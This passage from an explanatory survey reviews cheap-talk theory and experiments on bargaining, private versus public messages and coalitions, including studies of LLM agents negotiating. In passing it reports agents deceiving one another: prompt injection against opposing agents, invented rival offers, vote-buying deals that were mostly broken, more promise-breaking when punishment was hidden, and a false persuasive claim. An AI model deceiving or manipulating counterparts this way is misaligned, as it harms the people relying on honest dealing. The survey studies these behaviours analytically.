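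No equilibrium of the auction does better on average, even with free talk, but talk can change which trades happen and at what price. In *Cheap talk can matter in bargaining* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989), both sides can say whether they are keen before serious negotiation begins. Sounding keen weakens a buyer's position on price but makes the seller more willing to keep negotiating. A buyer who values the bicycle highly has more to lose if the talks end, so he will accept a worse price to keep them going, while a buyer with a low value won't. Both kinds of buyer can therefore be truthful about whether they are keen, although neither would truthfully state an exact value.

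Sellers on an online marketplace seem to face the same choice. *On the Empirical Content of Cheap-Talk Signaling* (Backus, Blake and Tadelis, 2019) used data on millions of online bargaining interactions and found that items listed at multiples of $100 drew offers 8% to 12% lower than other items but were 15% to 25% more likely to sell. A round asking price works as a signal that the seller is keen to sell, which a patient seller wouldn't want to send.

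*How Communication Improves Efficiency in Bargaining Games* (Valley, Thompson and colleagues, 2002) reports experiments in which pairs who could communicate before bidding realised more of the possible gains than any equilibrium allows, especially if they met face to face. The pairs often agreed on a single price that reflected both values, and then both bid it. For instance, if Susan's value is 0.5 and Roberto's is 0.6, they can both bid 0.55 and make a trade that would not happen in the linear equilibrium.

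Such pairs are more honest than people who care only about money should be. If Susan names her true value and expects to split the difference, Roberto can lower the price by understating his. McGinn, Thompson and Bazerman compared face-to-face talk, written messages and silence in the same kind of auction. They attributed the gains to disclosure and reciprocity, in which one person's openness encourages the other to be open. This resembles the over-communication that Cai and Wang found in senders, but here both sides have something to disclose. Meeting in person helped most, so the number of turns can't fully explain the gains.

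### Language models with and without words

When language models bargain, they usually send offers accompanied by other text. The text is cheap talk, but an offer isn't, because it becomes a deal if the other side accepts it. Removing the text therefore removes the cheap talk, but the agents can still communicate through their offers, since each side can learn a lot about what the other wants from a series of rejected offers.

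Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, made this comparison with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A seller and a buyer alternated offers for up to ten rounds, and each offer named a quantity and a total payment. Only the buyer knew whether demand for the product was high or low. The researchers ran 2,160 negotiations in which offers came with free text, and another 2,160 with bare offers:

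| | Offers with free text | Bare offers |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 98.9% | 96.4% |
| Share of possible surplus created | 95.4% | 92.8% |
| Average number of rounds | 2.98 | 3.15 |

Words helped only a little, and least for the strongest models. Removing them lowered the share of surplus created by 0.6 points for each provider's flagship and by 3.3 points for its weakest model. Agreement was also easy to reach in this game because every buyer and seller could gain from a deal, whereas in Susan and Roberto's auction, half of all pairs shouldn't trade.

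Prices tell a similar story. Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Rationalis?*, had four small OpenAI models negotiate the sale of a house. The seller would accept no less than $225,000 and the buyer would pay no more than $235,000. Each model played 100 negotiations against itself, and the researchers compared the results with existing data from people in the same scenario. These are the median prices, in thousands of dollars:

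| | Free text | Bare offers |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 230.0 | 230.0 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 228.5 | 228.0 |
| o4-mini | 226.3 | 226.0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 225.0 | 225.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 225.0 | 225.0 |

People split the difference whether or not they could talk, while two of the models left the seller with no gain in either case. The model buyers' offers centred on $225,000 in both formats, although the buyers weren't told that this was the seller's minimum. When the two sides could exchange only offers, the seller couldn't have revealed the minimum in conversation, so something else must have led the buyers to that figure, perhaps the recent sale prices that both sides could see.

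Shah and colleagues conclude that better models don't bargain better, but their evidence is weak because they tested only four small models from one company. In Liang and Xu's experiment, by contrast, the share of surplus created rose from 91.0% for the weakest models to 98.9% for the flagship models.

### More turns, or more offers?

Unlike those two experiments, *GLEE* (Shapira, Madmon and colleagues, 2024) varied how many turns the agents could take. Its benchmark covers more than 80,000 games between 13 models, the newest from early 2025. In the price negotiations, the seller names a price, the buyer accepts or makes a counteroffer, and so on. The game lasts one round, ten rounds, or a large number that the players don't know. In some games, the players can attach free text to their offers. An outcome counts as efficient if the players trade at a price that benefits both, or if they don't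 trade when the seller values the product more than the buyer does.

When the players didn't know each other's values, efficiency changed as follows, in percentage points compared with one round of bare offers:

| Length of game | Bare offers | Offers with free text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 round | 0 | −2.0 |
| 10 rounds | +9.2 | +8.3 |
| Long, with unknown end | +5.5 | +4.1 |

Going from one round to ten raised efficiency by 9.2 points without free text and by 10.3 with it. The margin of error is about 1.7 points, so these gains are practically the same. The extra rounds seem to have helped because they allowed more offers. With one round, the seller names a price and the buyer can only accept or reject it, so a seller who guesses too high loses the sale. With more rounds, a counteroffer can correct that mistake, even without free text.

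Text did help a little in another game from the same benchmark, in which two players divide a sum of money that may shrink with each delay. It raised efficiency by 0.6 to 1.9 points, depending on the length of the game and whether each player knew how much the other lost from delay.

*Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (2025) also varied the number of bargaining turns in 100 simulated legal disputes. More turns slightly raised the success rate and the degree of consensus, but hardly changed the parties' satisfaction or the risk of litigation. These measures don't show who gained from the extra turns.

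None of these experiments isolates the effect of the number of turns of talk. A test would have to fix the number of offers, say at three per side, and vary only how many messages the agents could exchange between offers. Comparing agents that choose to negotiate for different lengths of time doesn't isolate the effect either, because the agents may differ in other ways. For example, Liang and Xu's flagship models took more rounds than the weakest ones (3.25 against 2.75) and created more surplus, but they were also better at working out profitable contracts.

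Messages that are free to send can still reduce what agents gain from a deal if they take time. Liang and Xu told their agents that each round of delay would lower a deal's value, by 10% in some cases and by as much as 60% in others. In theory, the agents should have agreed after 1.25 rounds on average, but they took nearly three. After accounting for the value lost to delay, the share of surplus created fell from 95.4% to 66.2%. Qwen3-Max, Alibaba's flagship, was the slowest at 3.75 rounds, and its share fell from 98.7% to 50.8%. In games without this penalty, agents talked for even longer and created no more surplus.

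### Who gets the surplus

Reaching a deal and getting a good one are different skills, and the largest tournaments measure both. Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, had five models haggle over 600 products, with every model playing both roles against every model, for a total of 15,000 negotiations. Each side had a secret reservation price. For 400 of the products, a deal could benefit both sides, and the table covers only those:

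| Model | Share of surplus as buyer | Share as seller | Deal rate as buyer | Deal rate as seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 47% | 77% | 98% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45% | 73% | 97% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35% | 50% | 94% | 92% |
| GPT-4.1 | 34% | 58% | 94% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24% | 58% | 86% | 95% |

o3 bargained hard, but it still closed the most deals and got the largest share as both buyer and seller. As a seller, it first asked for about three times its minimum price, compared with about twice for the other models, and then lowered its price quickly. Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest as a buyer, and it got the smallest share and closed the fewest deals.

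Sellers got about 63% of the surplus on average. Bergemann and colleagues attribute this to the rule that the seller names the first price. But every seller went first, so their design can't separate the effect of going first from other advantages of being the seller. Liang and Xu varied who went first, and buyers got 54.1% when they went first and 52.8% when they went second. Another possible explanation for the sellers' larger share is that both sides in the tournament could look up past market prices, which were always above the seller's minimum.

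How the surplus was divided also depended on which company built the model. In Liang and Xu's study, when models played against copies of themselves, buyers got an average of 70% of the surplus with Alibaba's models, 50% with Google's and 40% with OpenAI's. The ordering was the same without free text, so it can't come from persuasive language alone. Text still affected some models. With GPT-5-mini, the buyer's share was 41.9% with text and 51.3% without it. Two of Google's models showed the opposite effect, and five of the nine models showed no detectable change. Opposite effects like these would at least partly cancel out in an average over all nine models.

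A model's results against itself are a poor guide to how it will do against others. As a seller, Qwen3-Max kept only 27% of the surplus against the other two flagships. Qwen3-Max buyers got 91% against a copy of themselves, but much of that probably came from facing such a weak seller.

The agents also underused their bargaining power. When delay hurt the buyer much more than the seller, the buyer should in theory have gotten 13% of the surplus, but model buyers got 40%. When delay hurt the seller more, buyers should have gotten 91%, but they got 71%. Liang and Xu report that all their factors together explain only about 15% of the variation in how agents split the surplus, and that patience accounts for 90% of that explained variation.

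*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to measuring the effect of what agents say. In its competition, 253 participants from more than 50 countries wrote instructions for negotiating agents. The agents all ran on GPT-4o-mini and met in about 120,000 negotiations over a chair, a tenancy and a job. (Liang and Xu cite a later count of 182,812 negotiations and 286 participants.) Another model scored how much each set of instructions emphasised warmth, meaning friendliness and empathy.

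Warm agents reached deals more often but got less from each deal, while dominant agents got more. In the tenancy and job negotiations, where both sides could gain by trading concessions on different issues, warm agents still earned more points overall because they reached more deals. All agents had the same model and channel, so the differences must come from the instructions. They may not come from the tone of the messages, though, because an agent told to be friendly may also make more generous offers. Running the same agents with offers but no messages would separate the effect of tone from the effect of the offers.

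Some participants had their agents use prompt injection, in which a message contains text meant to act as an instruction to the other agent. Vaccaro and colleagues list it among the tactics that negotiation theory doesn't explain. It doesn't fit the theory of cheap talk well either. Such a message meets the definition of cheap talk, but it interferes with how the listener decides, whereas in the theory a message can only change what the listener believes.

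### Secrets kept and given away

A bargainer can misstate its reservation value or reveal it, and the small models in the house sale did both. Sellers run by three of the four models often disclosed their minimum price early in the free-text negotiations, against their instructions. Some agents also invented a better alternative, such as another offer. This happened in 7% of negotiations with o4-mini and 5% with GPT-4.1-nano, compared with 3% for people. An extreme opening price, like o3's, may mislead the other side, but a seller who asks for three times her minimum has made no claim about what that minimum is.

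Liang and Xu's buyers had a similar secret, their level of demand, and those with high demand could pretend it was low to get better terms. Most didn't pretend in their opening offers. When buyers went first, those with high demand asked for 77.8 units on average and those with low demand for 41.6, close to the true average demands of 80 and 40. The equilibrium also has buyers reveal their demand when they go first, so these offers aren't a sign of naivety. In a model's classification of each turn, high-demand buyers imitated low-demand ones about 14% of the time. They did so least when delay was most costly to them, whereas the theory predicts the opposite.

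Some agents kept their limit secret but then agreed to deals beyond it. In Liang and Xu's main experiment, at least one side agreed to a loss in 19.2% of negotiations between the weakest models, 0.6% between mid-range models and none between flagship models. GPT-4o-mini, the model behind every agent in Vaccaro and colleagues' competition, had the highest rate, at 36.2%. In most of these mistakes, the buyer agreed to pay more than it could expect to earn. Expected earnings are harder for a buyer to calculate than it is for a seller to check whether a payment covers its costs.

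Pressure from the other side can also lead to such losses. In 200 of Bergemann and colleagues' product listings, the seller's minimum was higher than the buyer's maximum, so any deal would mean a loss for at least one side. GPT-4.1 as a seller accepted a loss in 2.3% of these cases on average, but in 11.5% when the buyer was o3. The buyer could use both offers and messages, so the tournament doesn't show whether o3's messages or its low bids led to those deals.

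## Private messages compared with public ones

When Susan haggles with Roberto over a bicycle, only he hears what she says. If a third player joins, she can speak to both listeners together or to each one alone. Farrell and Gibbons (1989) showed in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* how this choice can determine whether either listener should believe her.

### One speaker and two listeners

Suppose Susan runs a company, and only she knows whether it has had a strong year or a weak one. Her bank wants to offer a large loan after a strong year and a small one after a weak year. The union wants to demand a large pay rise after a strong year and a small one after a weak year. Susan's payoff is the sum of what she gets from each of their decisions.

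She gains v₁ in a strong year, and v₂ in a weak year, if the bank believes the truth rather than the opposite. If either number is negative, she would rather mislead the bank in that kind of year, so the bank can trust what she tells it privately only if neither is negative. The same goes for the union, with w₁ and w₂. Both listeners hear a public statement, so they can trust it only if neither total, v₁ + w₁ or v₂ + w₂, is negative.

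Here are three cases, with the strong year's number first:

| Case | Bank | Union | Total | Who can trust her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual discipline | 3, −1 | −1, 3 | 2, 2 | Nobody in private, both in public |
| One-sided discipline | 3, 3 | −1, 1 | 2, 4 | Only the bank in private, both in public |
| Subversion | 1, 1 | −3, 1 | −2, 2 | Only the bank in private, nobody in public |

Under mutual discipline, Susan always wants the bank to think the year was strong and the union to think it was weak. In private, she would tell them so every year, whether or not it was true, so neither should trust her. In public, she has to tell both the same thing. If she claims that a weak year was strong, she gains 1 from the bank but loses 3 with the union, so she does better to tell the truth.

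Under one-sided discipline, she always wants the bank to know the truth, perhaps because a loan of the wrong size would hurt her. She would still like the union to think every year was weak. But lying publicly after a strong year would save her 1 in wages and lose her 3 at the bank, so the union can trust what she says when the bank is also listening.

Under subversion, wages matter more to her than the loan. A public lie after a strong year now saves her 3 and costs her only 1, so she would announce a weak year every time. The bank therefore learns nothing from her public statements, though it could have trusted what she told it in private. Farrell and Gibbons suggest letters of recommendation as an example, since a writer may be less honest if the subject will read the letter.

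If Susan would be honest with each listener in private, she will also be honest in public, because her gain from honesty with each listener isn't negative, so the total can't be either. This result depends on there being only two states. In *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences*, McLean (2008) gave the sender three possible types and found cases in which private messages can convey information although no public message is credible.

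But a speaker may not want to be believable. Under mutual discipline, honest public statements give Susan 2 in either kind of year. Suppose, though, that the bank offers the large loan and the union asks for the small rise if they hear nothing. Susan then gets 3 by keeping quiet, from the bank in a strong year and from the union in a weak one. Farrell and Gibbons expect such a speaker to refuse to speak in public, though she might be happy to make meaningless statements in private. They leave open what a listener should conclude when a speaker tells him something in private that she could have said in public.

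### Tests with people

Battaglini and Makarov (2010), in *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, tested the theory on 48 Princeton students. They built each three-person game by adding together two games with one receiver each, so they could see what changed when a second receiver heard the same message. They covered the three cases above, plus one in which everyone can trust the sender and one in which nobody can, and made two comparisons for each case. Senders adjusted their honesty as predicted in all ten comparisons, and receivers adjusted their trust as predicted in eight. Receivers focused on their own relationship with the sender and partly ignored the other receiver, but they improved with practice.

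Drugov, Hernán-González and colleagues (2013), in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, also found that senders were more honest in public, but the effect was much smaller than the theory predicts. Their subjects talked to two receivers both privately and publicly, so the number of receivers stayed the same when the message became public. Battaglini and Makarov's comparisons changed both at once.

### Opening a private line beside a public one

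Agents often have both public and private channels. In theory, adding a private channel to a public one can't make the best equilibrium worse, because everyone can ignore the private messages. *How to talk to multiple audiences* (Goltsman and Pavlov, 2011) shows that adding one can make the best equilibrium better. The paper extends the Crawford–Sobel model to two receivers. The state is again a number between 0 and 1, and the sender wants both receivers' actions to equal it. Each receiver wants an action that differs from the state by his own bias.

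With squared losses, a sender who speaks publicly to two receivers behaves as if she faced one receiver whose bias is the average of theirs. If the biases are −0.5 and 0.5, neither receiver can learn anything in private, but the average is zero, so she can tell them both the exact state in public. If the biases are 0 and 0.5, she can tell the unbiased receiver everything in private, but in public the average bias is 0.25 and she can't credibly tell either receiver anything.

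Now take biases of 0 and 0.25. The sender's average loss depends on her channels:

| Channels | What the sender reveals | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Private only | The exact state, to the unbiased receiver | 0.146 |
| Public only | Whether the state is above 0.75, to both | 0.135 |
| Both | Whether the state is above 0.732, to both, and then the exact state to the unbiased receiver if it is | 0.129 |

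When the state is below 0.732, the sender tells the unbiased receiver nothing beyond "low", even though the two of them want exactly the same thing. The other receiver wants a higher action than the sender does, which tempts the sender to call a high state low. She has a reason to admit that the state is high because she can then give the unbiased receiver exact information. If she could also do that after saying "low", she would lose this incentive, and the biased receiver could no longer trust her.

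Such equilibria require listeners to know which private messages to ignore. Suppose that Susan, in the mutual discipline case, publicly announces a weak year and then privately tells the bank, "It was really a strong year, I only said that for the union." If the bank believed her, she would get 3 in either kind of year instead of the 2 she gets from honesty. She would then say both things every year, and neither message would be informative. Her public announcements can stay honest only if the bank ignores the private message. A language model might believe it if the model were as trusting as Alex, the tourist who took a blogger's paid recommendations at face value.

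### Instructions that only one player knows

Private lines can also help players coordinate when nobody has a fact to report. Suppose Susan and Roberto each decide whether to insist on something or give way:

| | Roberto: give way | Roberto: insist |
|---|---|---|
| Susan: give way | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| Susan: insist | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

The game has three equilibria. In two of them, one player insists and the other gives way. In the third, each player gives way with probability 2/3, for an average payoff of 4.67 each. Both giving way isn't an equilibrium, because either player could get 7 by insisting instead. If the players talk openly, they can use a lottery to choose among the three equilibria, but they can't average more than 4.67 each.

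An impartial friend can do better by instructing each player privately. She draws one of three equally likely cards, which say that both should give way, that only Susan should insist, or that only Roberto should, and tells each player only their own instruction. If Susan is told to insist, she knows Roberto will give way, so she obeys and gets 7. If she is told to give way, Roberto is equally likely to insist or give way, so obeying is worth 4 to her on average and insisting is worth 3.5. Roberto reasons the same way, so both obey, and each gets 5 on average. Game theorists call such a scheme a correlated equilibrium.

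The scheme needs secrecy, because Susan would insist if she learned that Roberto's card also told him to give way. Vida and Forges (2011) point out in *Implementation of Communication Equilibria by Correlated Cheap Talk* that two players in a plain conversation both know every message, so they can't imitate the friend's private instructions.

With more players, private messages can replace the friend who draws the card. Bárány (1992), in *Fair Distribution Protocols or How the Players Replace Fortune*, proved that four or more players can always do this by conversation alone. Forges (1990), in *Universal Mechanisms*, gave a similar result for games in which at least four players also have private information. The players can't let one of themselves draw the card, because that player has a stake in the outcome. In Bárány's procedure, two players make the draw jointly so that neither controls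 it, and the others receive their instructions in scrambled pieces. Two players separately send each later piece, so if one of them lies, the two versions don't match.

*Unmediated communication in games with (in)complete information* (Laclau, Vida and Azacis, 2024) strengthened the result for four players by combining private and public messages. The players exchange scrambled pieces in private and then announce check codes in public. If the codes reveal a lie, the players can identify the liar and use another draw, made at the same time, in which the liar sent no messages.

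### Five agents and a shared pot

Seyedin and colleagues compared public and private messages among language models in their Hierarchical Game. The game adds a manager, elections and a salary to the social dilemma described earlier, in which five agents each get 20 tokens, and every token put in the pot returns 0.32 to each agent.

They compared channels in groups without a manager. Each group contained five copies of one model, played 20 rounds and had instructions to maximise each agent's own earnings. In every round, an agent could send one message to everyone, one message to an agent of its choice, both or neither, depending on the condition. The first table gives the share of decisions in which agents contributed anything:

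| Model | Silence | Public only | Private only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97% | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55.5% | 99.5% | 31.5% | 93% |
| Grok 3 | 4.5% | 95% | 77.5% | 95% |
| Qwen Plus | 0% | 55.5% | 15.5% | 62% |
| Average | 59.4% | 91.7% | 70.4% | 91.7% |

The second gives the average contribution, in tokens out of 20:

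| Model | Silence | Public only | Private only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.0 | 20.0 | 16.6 | 19.9 |
| GPT-4o | 9.95 | 12.4 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 9.7 | 15.1 | 13.5 | 15.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.6 | 15.0 | 3.3 | 18.5 |
| Grok 3 | 0.4 | 19.0 | 12.2 | 19.0 |
| Qwen Plus | 0.0 | 5.25 | 1.22 | 5.68 |
| Average | 5.9 | 14.5 | 9.5 | 14.7 |

The percentages are a crude measure, because an agent that gives 1 token counts the same as one that gives all 20. Claude's agents contributed in every round of every condition, but they gave twice as much with public messages as in silence. If agents give c tokens on average, they earn an average of 20 + 0.6c per round, or 23.6 in silence, 25.7 with private messages and 28.7 with public ones.

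Average cooperation stayed at 91.7% when private messages were added to public ones, but individual models' results changed. Gemini's cooperation rate fell by 6.5 points, Qwen's rose by 6.5, and GPT-4o's contributions fell back from 12.4 tokens to 10.0. Some of these changes may be due to chance.

Private messages probably did worse than public ones partly because two agents in this game can't profit from a deal between themselves, as two countries in the board game Diplomacy or two sellers fixing a price can. If two agents privately agree to contribute 10 tokens each, each gets back 6.4 and loses 3.6. With three agents, each gets back 0.96 tokens for every token they contribute, which is still a small loss. With four, each gets back 1.28 and makes a profit. One of Qwen's private messages offered to match a contribution of 10 tokens and added, "Together we'll both gain more," which is false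 unless other agents contribute more as a result.

A private message also reaches only one agent instead of four, so private messages might have done worse even if every agent had been honest in both channels. The study can't show whether agents were as honest in private as in public, because its test for broken promises covered only public messages.

### Can private talk be worse than silence?

Seyedin and colleagues report that private messages alone can be worse for cooperation than no messages. Only Gemini's results support this, with a cooperation rate of 31.5% with private messages and 55.5% without. The other five models cooperated at least as often with private messages as without, and Grok did so far more often.

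The paper contains a second test of silent groups without a manager, and some models' results were very different from those in the first. Gemini cooperated in 55.5% of decisions in the first test and 96% in the second, while DeepSeek fell from 97% to 64%. Gemini's performance with private messages looks even worse when compared with the 96% figure. But if two runs of the same condition can differ by 40 points, a drop of 24 points may be due to chance.

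The number of games also seems smaller than the main text suggests. The main text gives five per condition, while the appendix gives two to five. Five games would produce 500 decisions, and a cooperation rate of 55.5% would then require 277.5 cooperative decisions, which is impossible. The cooperation rates fit 200 decisions, or two games. The agents in each game react to one another for 20 rounds, so one group that stops cooperating early can move the result by tens of percentage points.

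Seyedin and colleagues suggest that private messages encourage side deals and promises that nobody can enforce. But nobody can enforce the public promises in this game either. The explanation also does not fit Gemini, which made no private deals in the groups with an unpaid manager.

Gemini also hardly used the private channel. Across all the experiments, it sent 4 private messages per 100 decisions and Grok sent 1, compared with 43 for Claude. Yet private messages supposedly lowered Gemini's cooperation by 24 points and raised Grok's by 73. Both models may have sent more private messages when they had no other channel. If they didn't, the prompt's mention of a channel must have affected cooperation more than the messages themselves, as in Chupilkin's war game. The prompt for the silent groups may also have contributed to these differences, since it told agents that they couldn't communicate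 and should consider only the state of the game.

### A manager, elections and votes for sale

In later experiments, one agent was the manager and could see what each agent contributed, while the others saw only the total. The manager could also spend up to 10 tokens per round on punishment and 10 on rewards. Each token it spent took 3 tokens from the agent it punished or gave 3 to the agent it rewarded. In most of these experiments, the group elected its manager every five rounds. Before the vote, candidates made public speeches and could send private offers to individual voters.

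According to the paper's abstract, Grok's cooperation rose from 16% to 100% once a manager could punish it. But every group with a manager also had both public and private messages, and Grok's groups had already reached 95% with messages and no manager. Qwen's groups cooperated 62% of the time with both kinds of message and no manager, and between 56% and 76% of the time with a manager. The messages seem to account for most of the improvement in both models.

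Private deals became more common when the manager received a salary of 5 tokens per round. The table gives the number of offers per 100 decisions:

| Model | Unpaid manager | Paid manager |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 20.0 | 23.8 |
| Qwen | 12.0 | 26.0 |
| Gemini | 0 | 7.2 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 4.2 |
| Grok | 0 | 1.4 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 |

It makes sense for a salary to have this effect, because the manager pays for rewards out of its own earnings and an unpaid manager gains nothing directly from buying votes. With a salary of 5 tokens per round, it could spend 4 on rewards, which gives its supporters 12, and still keep 1. When the job instead cost the manager 3 tokens per round, agents offered fewer deals.

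Claude's offers under an unpaid manager are harder to explain as vote-buying. In one, it asked for a vote and promised to push for high contributions and reward agents who cooperated. A manager that kept such a promise could raise everyone's earnings, including its own. The count of deals may also include offers unrelated to votes. The paper defines a deal as an exchange of a vote for a reward, but in several of its examples, including Qwen's offer to match 10 tokens, agents only propose contributing together. The researchers say they have not checked these categories against human judgement.

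Agents kept only 18% of the deals that researchers could trace from vote to reward. Voters broke 39% and managers broke 33%, and the paper doesn't explain the other 10%. These deals are still cheap talk. A voter can promise its vote to several candidates, and a manager who has won saves tokens by not paying, at least until the next election. Secrecy may make cheating easier because nobody else knows about the promise, but the experiment has no public vote deals for comparison, so it can't show whether secrecy caused the low rate.

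Buying votes rarely changed who was in charge. Groups of identical models never replaced their first elected manager in 27 elections, and groups of different models did so in 4 of 48. Opposition votes usually split among several challengers, which let the incumbent win without a majority.

Mixed groups with an elected manager contributed almost all the time, even when Qwen was a member. Without a manager, the mix that excluded Qwen still cooperated 99.5% of the time, while those that included it cooperated between 80.5% and 90% of the time. Seyedin and colleagues conclude that a group can contain one defector but not two, because a group of four Claude agents and one Qwen agent cooperated 99.5% of the time. But a group with Qwen and four different models, none of them Grok, cooperated only 85.5% of the time, so the identity of the other four seems to matter as well as the number of defectors.

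The researchers also put one model in permanent charge of four copies of another. Claude's agents contributed 10.0 tokens under a Qwen manager and 19.9 under a Grok manager. None of the managers in these games punished or rewarded anyone, so any influence they had must have come from their messages, their own contributions or the possibility of punishment. By contrast, telling agents that the other players were humans or AI systems changed cooperation by less than 5 points in five of the six models.

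### When others can't see the punishment

In another experiment, all the agents could send both public and private messages, and the researchers varied who learned about punishments. In the transparent version, everyone saw who was punished and why. In the hidden version, only the punished agent saw this information. In the anonymous version, the punished agent saw that it had lost tokens but received no explanation.

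The researchers counted a promise as broken if the contribution differed from it by more than 5 tokens or by more than 25%. The share of broken promises rose from zero in the transparent version to 2.0% for Claude, 2.4% for GPT-4o and 4.3% for Grok in the anonymous version. DeepSeek broke no promises in any version, while Qwen broke about 21% whatever the other agents could see. Gemini's share rose from 4.2% in the transparent version to 7.3% in the anonymous one, but was highest (11.3%) in the hidden version, where punished agents knew more than in the anonymous one.

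Seyedin and colleagues compare this with evidence that people behave better when they feel watched. The comparison is loose, because the manager saw every contribution in all three versions and could punish a liar just as easily. The difference was that the other agents could no longer learn from the example. The increases are also small, since 2.4% would be only 12 broken promises even with five games and a promise from every agent in every round. The paper is also unclear about which models took part, because its appendix lists four for this experiment but its results cover all six.

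### Changing only who can read the message

A clean test of secrecy would keep the text and the number of readers the same. For example, an agent could send a message to all four others as either a public post or four private copies. The difference is that with the public post, each recipient would know that the others had read it.

Knowing what the other players have heard could matter a great deal in a stag hunt with four hunters, where hunting stag succeeds only if everyone joins in. If Susan publicly says "stag", Roberto knows that the other two have heard it as well. If she tells him privately, he learns something about her plans but can't tell what she has said to the other two, and they can't tell what she has said to him.

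El Mir and colleagues' ring and star experiments, described earlier, come closest to such a test among language models. Knowing that others might have heard something different seems to have done more damage than missing what was said, though the prompt also encouraged agents to worry about this possibility.

The gap that Galanis found between traders' private notes and their public comments provides little evidence about private messages. No other trader could read the notes, so traders could not use them to persuade or mislead each other.

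## Alliances and side deals among many players

Two agents in the shared-pot game couldn't profit from a private deal, but in other games two players can gain at the expense of a third. Two committee members can vote themselves the whole budget, and two sellers can agree on a price that a buyer has to pay. Private talk matters most in these games because a victim who heard about the deal could try to break it up with a better offer.

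### Dividing 100 among three

Susan, Roberto and Nadia have 100 to divide, and any two of them can settle the division by majority vote. A side deal can overturn any division, because the two players who get the least have at most 66.7 between them and can both gain by splitting the whole 100. If Susan and Roberto agree on 50 each, Nadia can offer Roberto 60 and keep 40. Susan can then offer Nadia 50, and the counteroffers can continue without end.

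David Baron and John Ferejohn published a model in 1989 with rules that stop this cycle. A random draw picks one player to propose a division, and all three vote on it at once. If it fails, another draw picks a new proposer. Suppose the draw picks Susan and delay costs nothing. If her proposal fails, the players are back where they started, and each can expect 33.3 on average. Roberto and Nadia should therefore each accept 33.3. Susan needs only one of them, so she proposes 66.7 for herself, 33.3 for Roberto and nothing for Nadia. (This prediction assumes that players ignore what happened in earlier rounds. Without that assumption, the game has many other equilibria.)

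In practice, Susan may not know how little Roberto would accept, so she might offer him 45 to be safe. With private messages, she can ask both Roberto and Nadia for a price. Say Roberto wants 50 and Nadia wants 45. Susan tells Roberto that she has a better offer, so he comes down to 40, and Nadia then comes down to 38, because each would rather take a little less than get nothing. Even if the two had agreed to hold out for 50, either could gain by secretly undercutting the other. Susan could also falsely tell each that the other had asked for only 35. As in the two-audience model, she couldn't tell them different things if both were listening.

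In theory, the bidding stops at 33.3 because promises aren't binding. If Nadia promised to accept 20 and Susan proposed it, Nadia would do better to vote no and wait for the next draw. If the promises were enforceable, she and Roberto could bid each other down almost to zero.

### Human committees with a chat window

*Communication in multilateral bargaining* (Agranov and Tergiman, 2014) tested this with groups of five students who had 250 tokens to divide by majority vote. The budget shrank by 20% whenever a proposal failed. In theory, the proposer should give 40 tokens to each of two partners and keep 170. In some groups, members could use a chat window to write to everyone or to anyone they chose before the proposer submitted a division. *Communication in Bargaining Games with Unanimity* (Agranov and Tergiman, 2018) repeated the experiment but required all five members to agree. In theory,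 the proposer should then give 40 tokens to each of the other four and keep 90.

The table covers the last five of 15 games. The proposer's tokens are averages for proposals that passed at the first attempt.

| | Theory | No chat | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposer's tokens, majority rule | 170 | 110 | 144 |
| Proposer's tokens, unanimity rule | 90 | 64 | 50 |
| First proposals that failed, majority rule | 0% | 13% | 15% |
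| First proposals that failed, unanimity rule | 0% | 44% | 7% |

Under majority rule, chat gained the proposer 34 extra tokens, which came from the other four players. In the last five games, at least one voter said how many tokens they wanted for their vote in 93% of conversations. Proposers tended to choose the two voters who asked for the least, and those they left out tended to ask for less in the next game. Experience alone did not produce the proposers' gain, as proposers in groups that played 30 games without chat averaged only 105 tokens in the second half.

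Fewer than 10% of the messages about prices went to the whole group, but the students did not lie much in private. Proposers didn't invent lower rival bids, and voters in the winning coalition accepted 96% of offers that met their stated price. The students' promises were easier to keep than those in the Hierarchical Game of Seyedin and colleagues, where agents traded votes for rewards and broke most of their deals. A voter who had asked for 50 tokens gained by accepting them, since a failed proposal left each player with an expected 40.

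Under the unanimity rule, chat had the opposite effect. A voter can't win a place in the coalition by offering to accept a smaller share, because the proposer needs every vote. About 90% of the non-proposers who discussed the game wrote only to the whole group, and 80% of the conversations about the game included appeals to fairness. With chat, 94% of the proposals that passed at the first attempt were exactly equal splits, compared with 13% without it. Groups with chat lost about 1% of their budget to delay, while those without it lost 15%.

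The students didn't need to repeat these appeals every time. In 12 of the last 75 games with chat, the proposer submitted a division before anyone wrote anything, and more than 80% of those proposals were still equal splits. By then everyone had played at least ten games with chat, so earlier conversations may have established equal splits as the norm.

Both experiments let people send both public and private messages. They therefore show which audience people choose under each voting rule, but not what would happen if only one kind of message were available.

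The economists Andrzej Baranski and John Kagel ran an experiment closer to Susan's committee, in which three people divided $30 by majority vote and delay cost nothing. According to Agranov and Tergiman, proposers took $14.60 on average without communication and between $17.60 and $19 with it. On a budget of 100, that is a rise from 49 to between 59 and 63, compared with the predicted 66.7. Voters also asked proposers to leave out the member whose vote the proposers didn't need.

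### Diplomacy and Cicero

The board game Diplomacy has become the standard test of whether an AI agent can form alliances. Seven players each lead a European power before the First World War and compete for 34 supply centres, of which a player needs 18 to win. Each turn, the players negotiate, largely in private, then write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. The rules do not require them to keep their promises.

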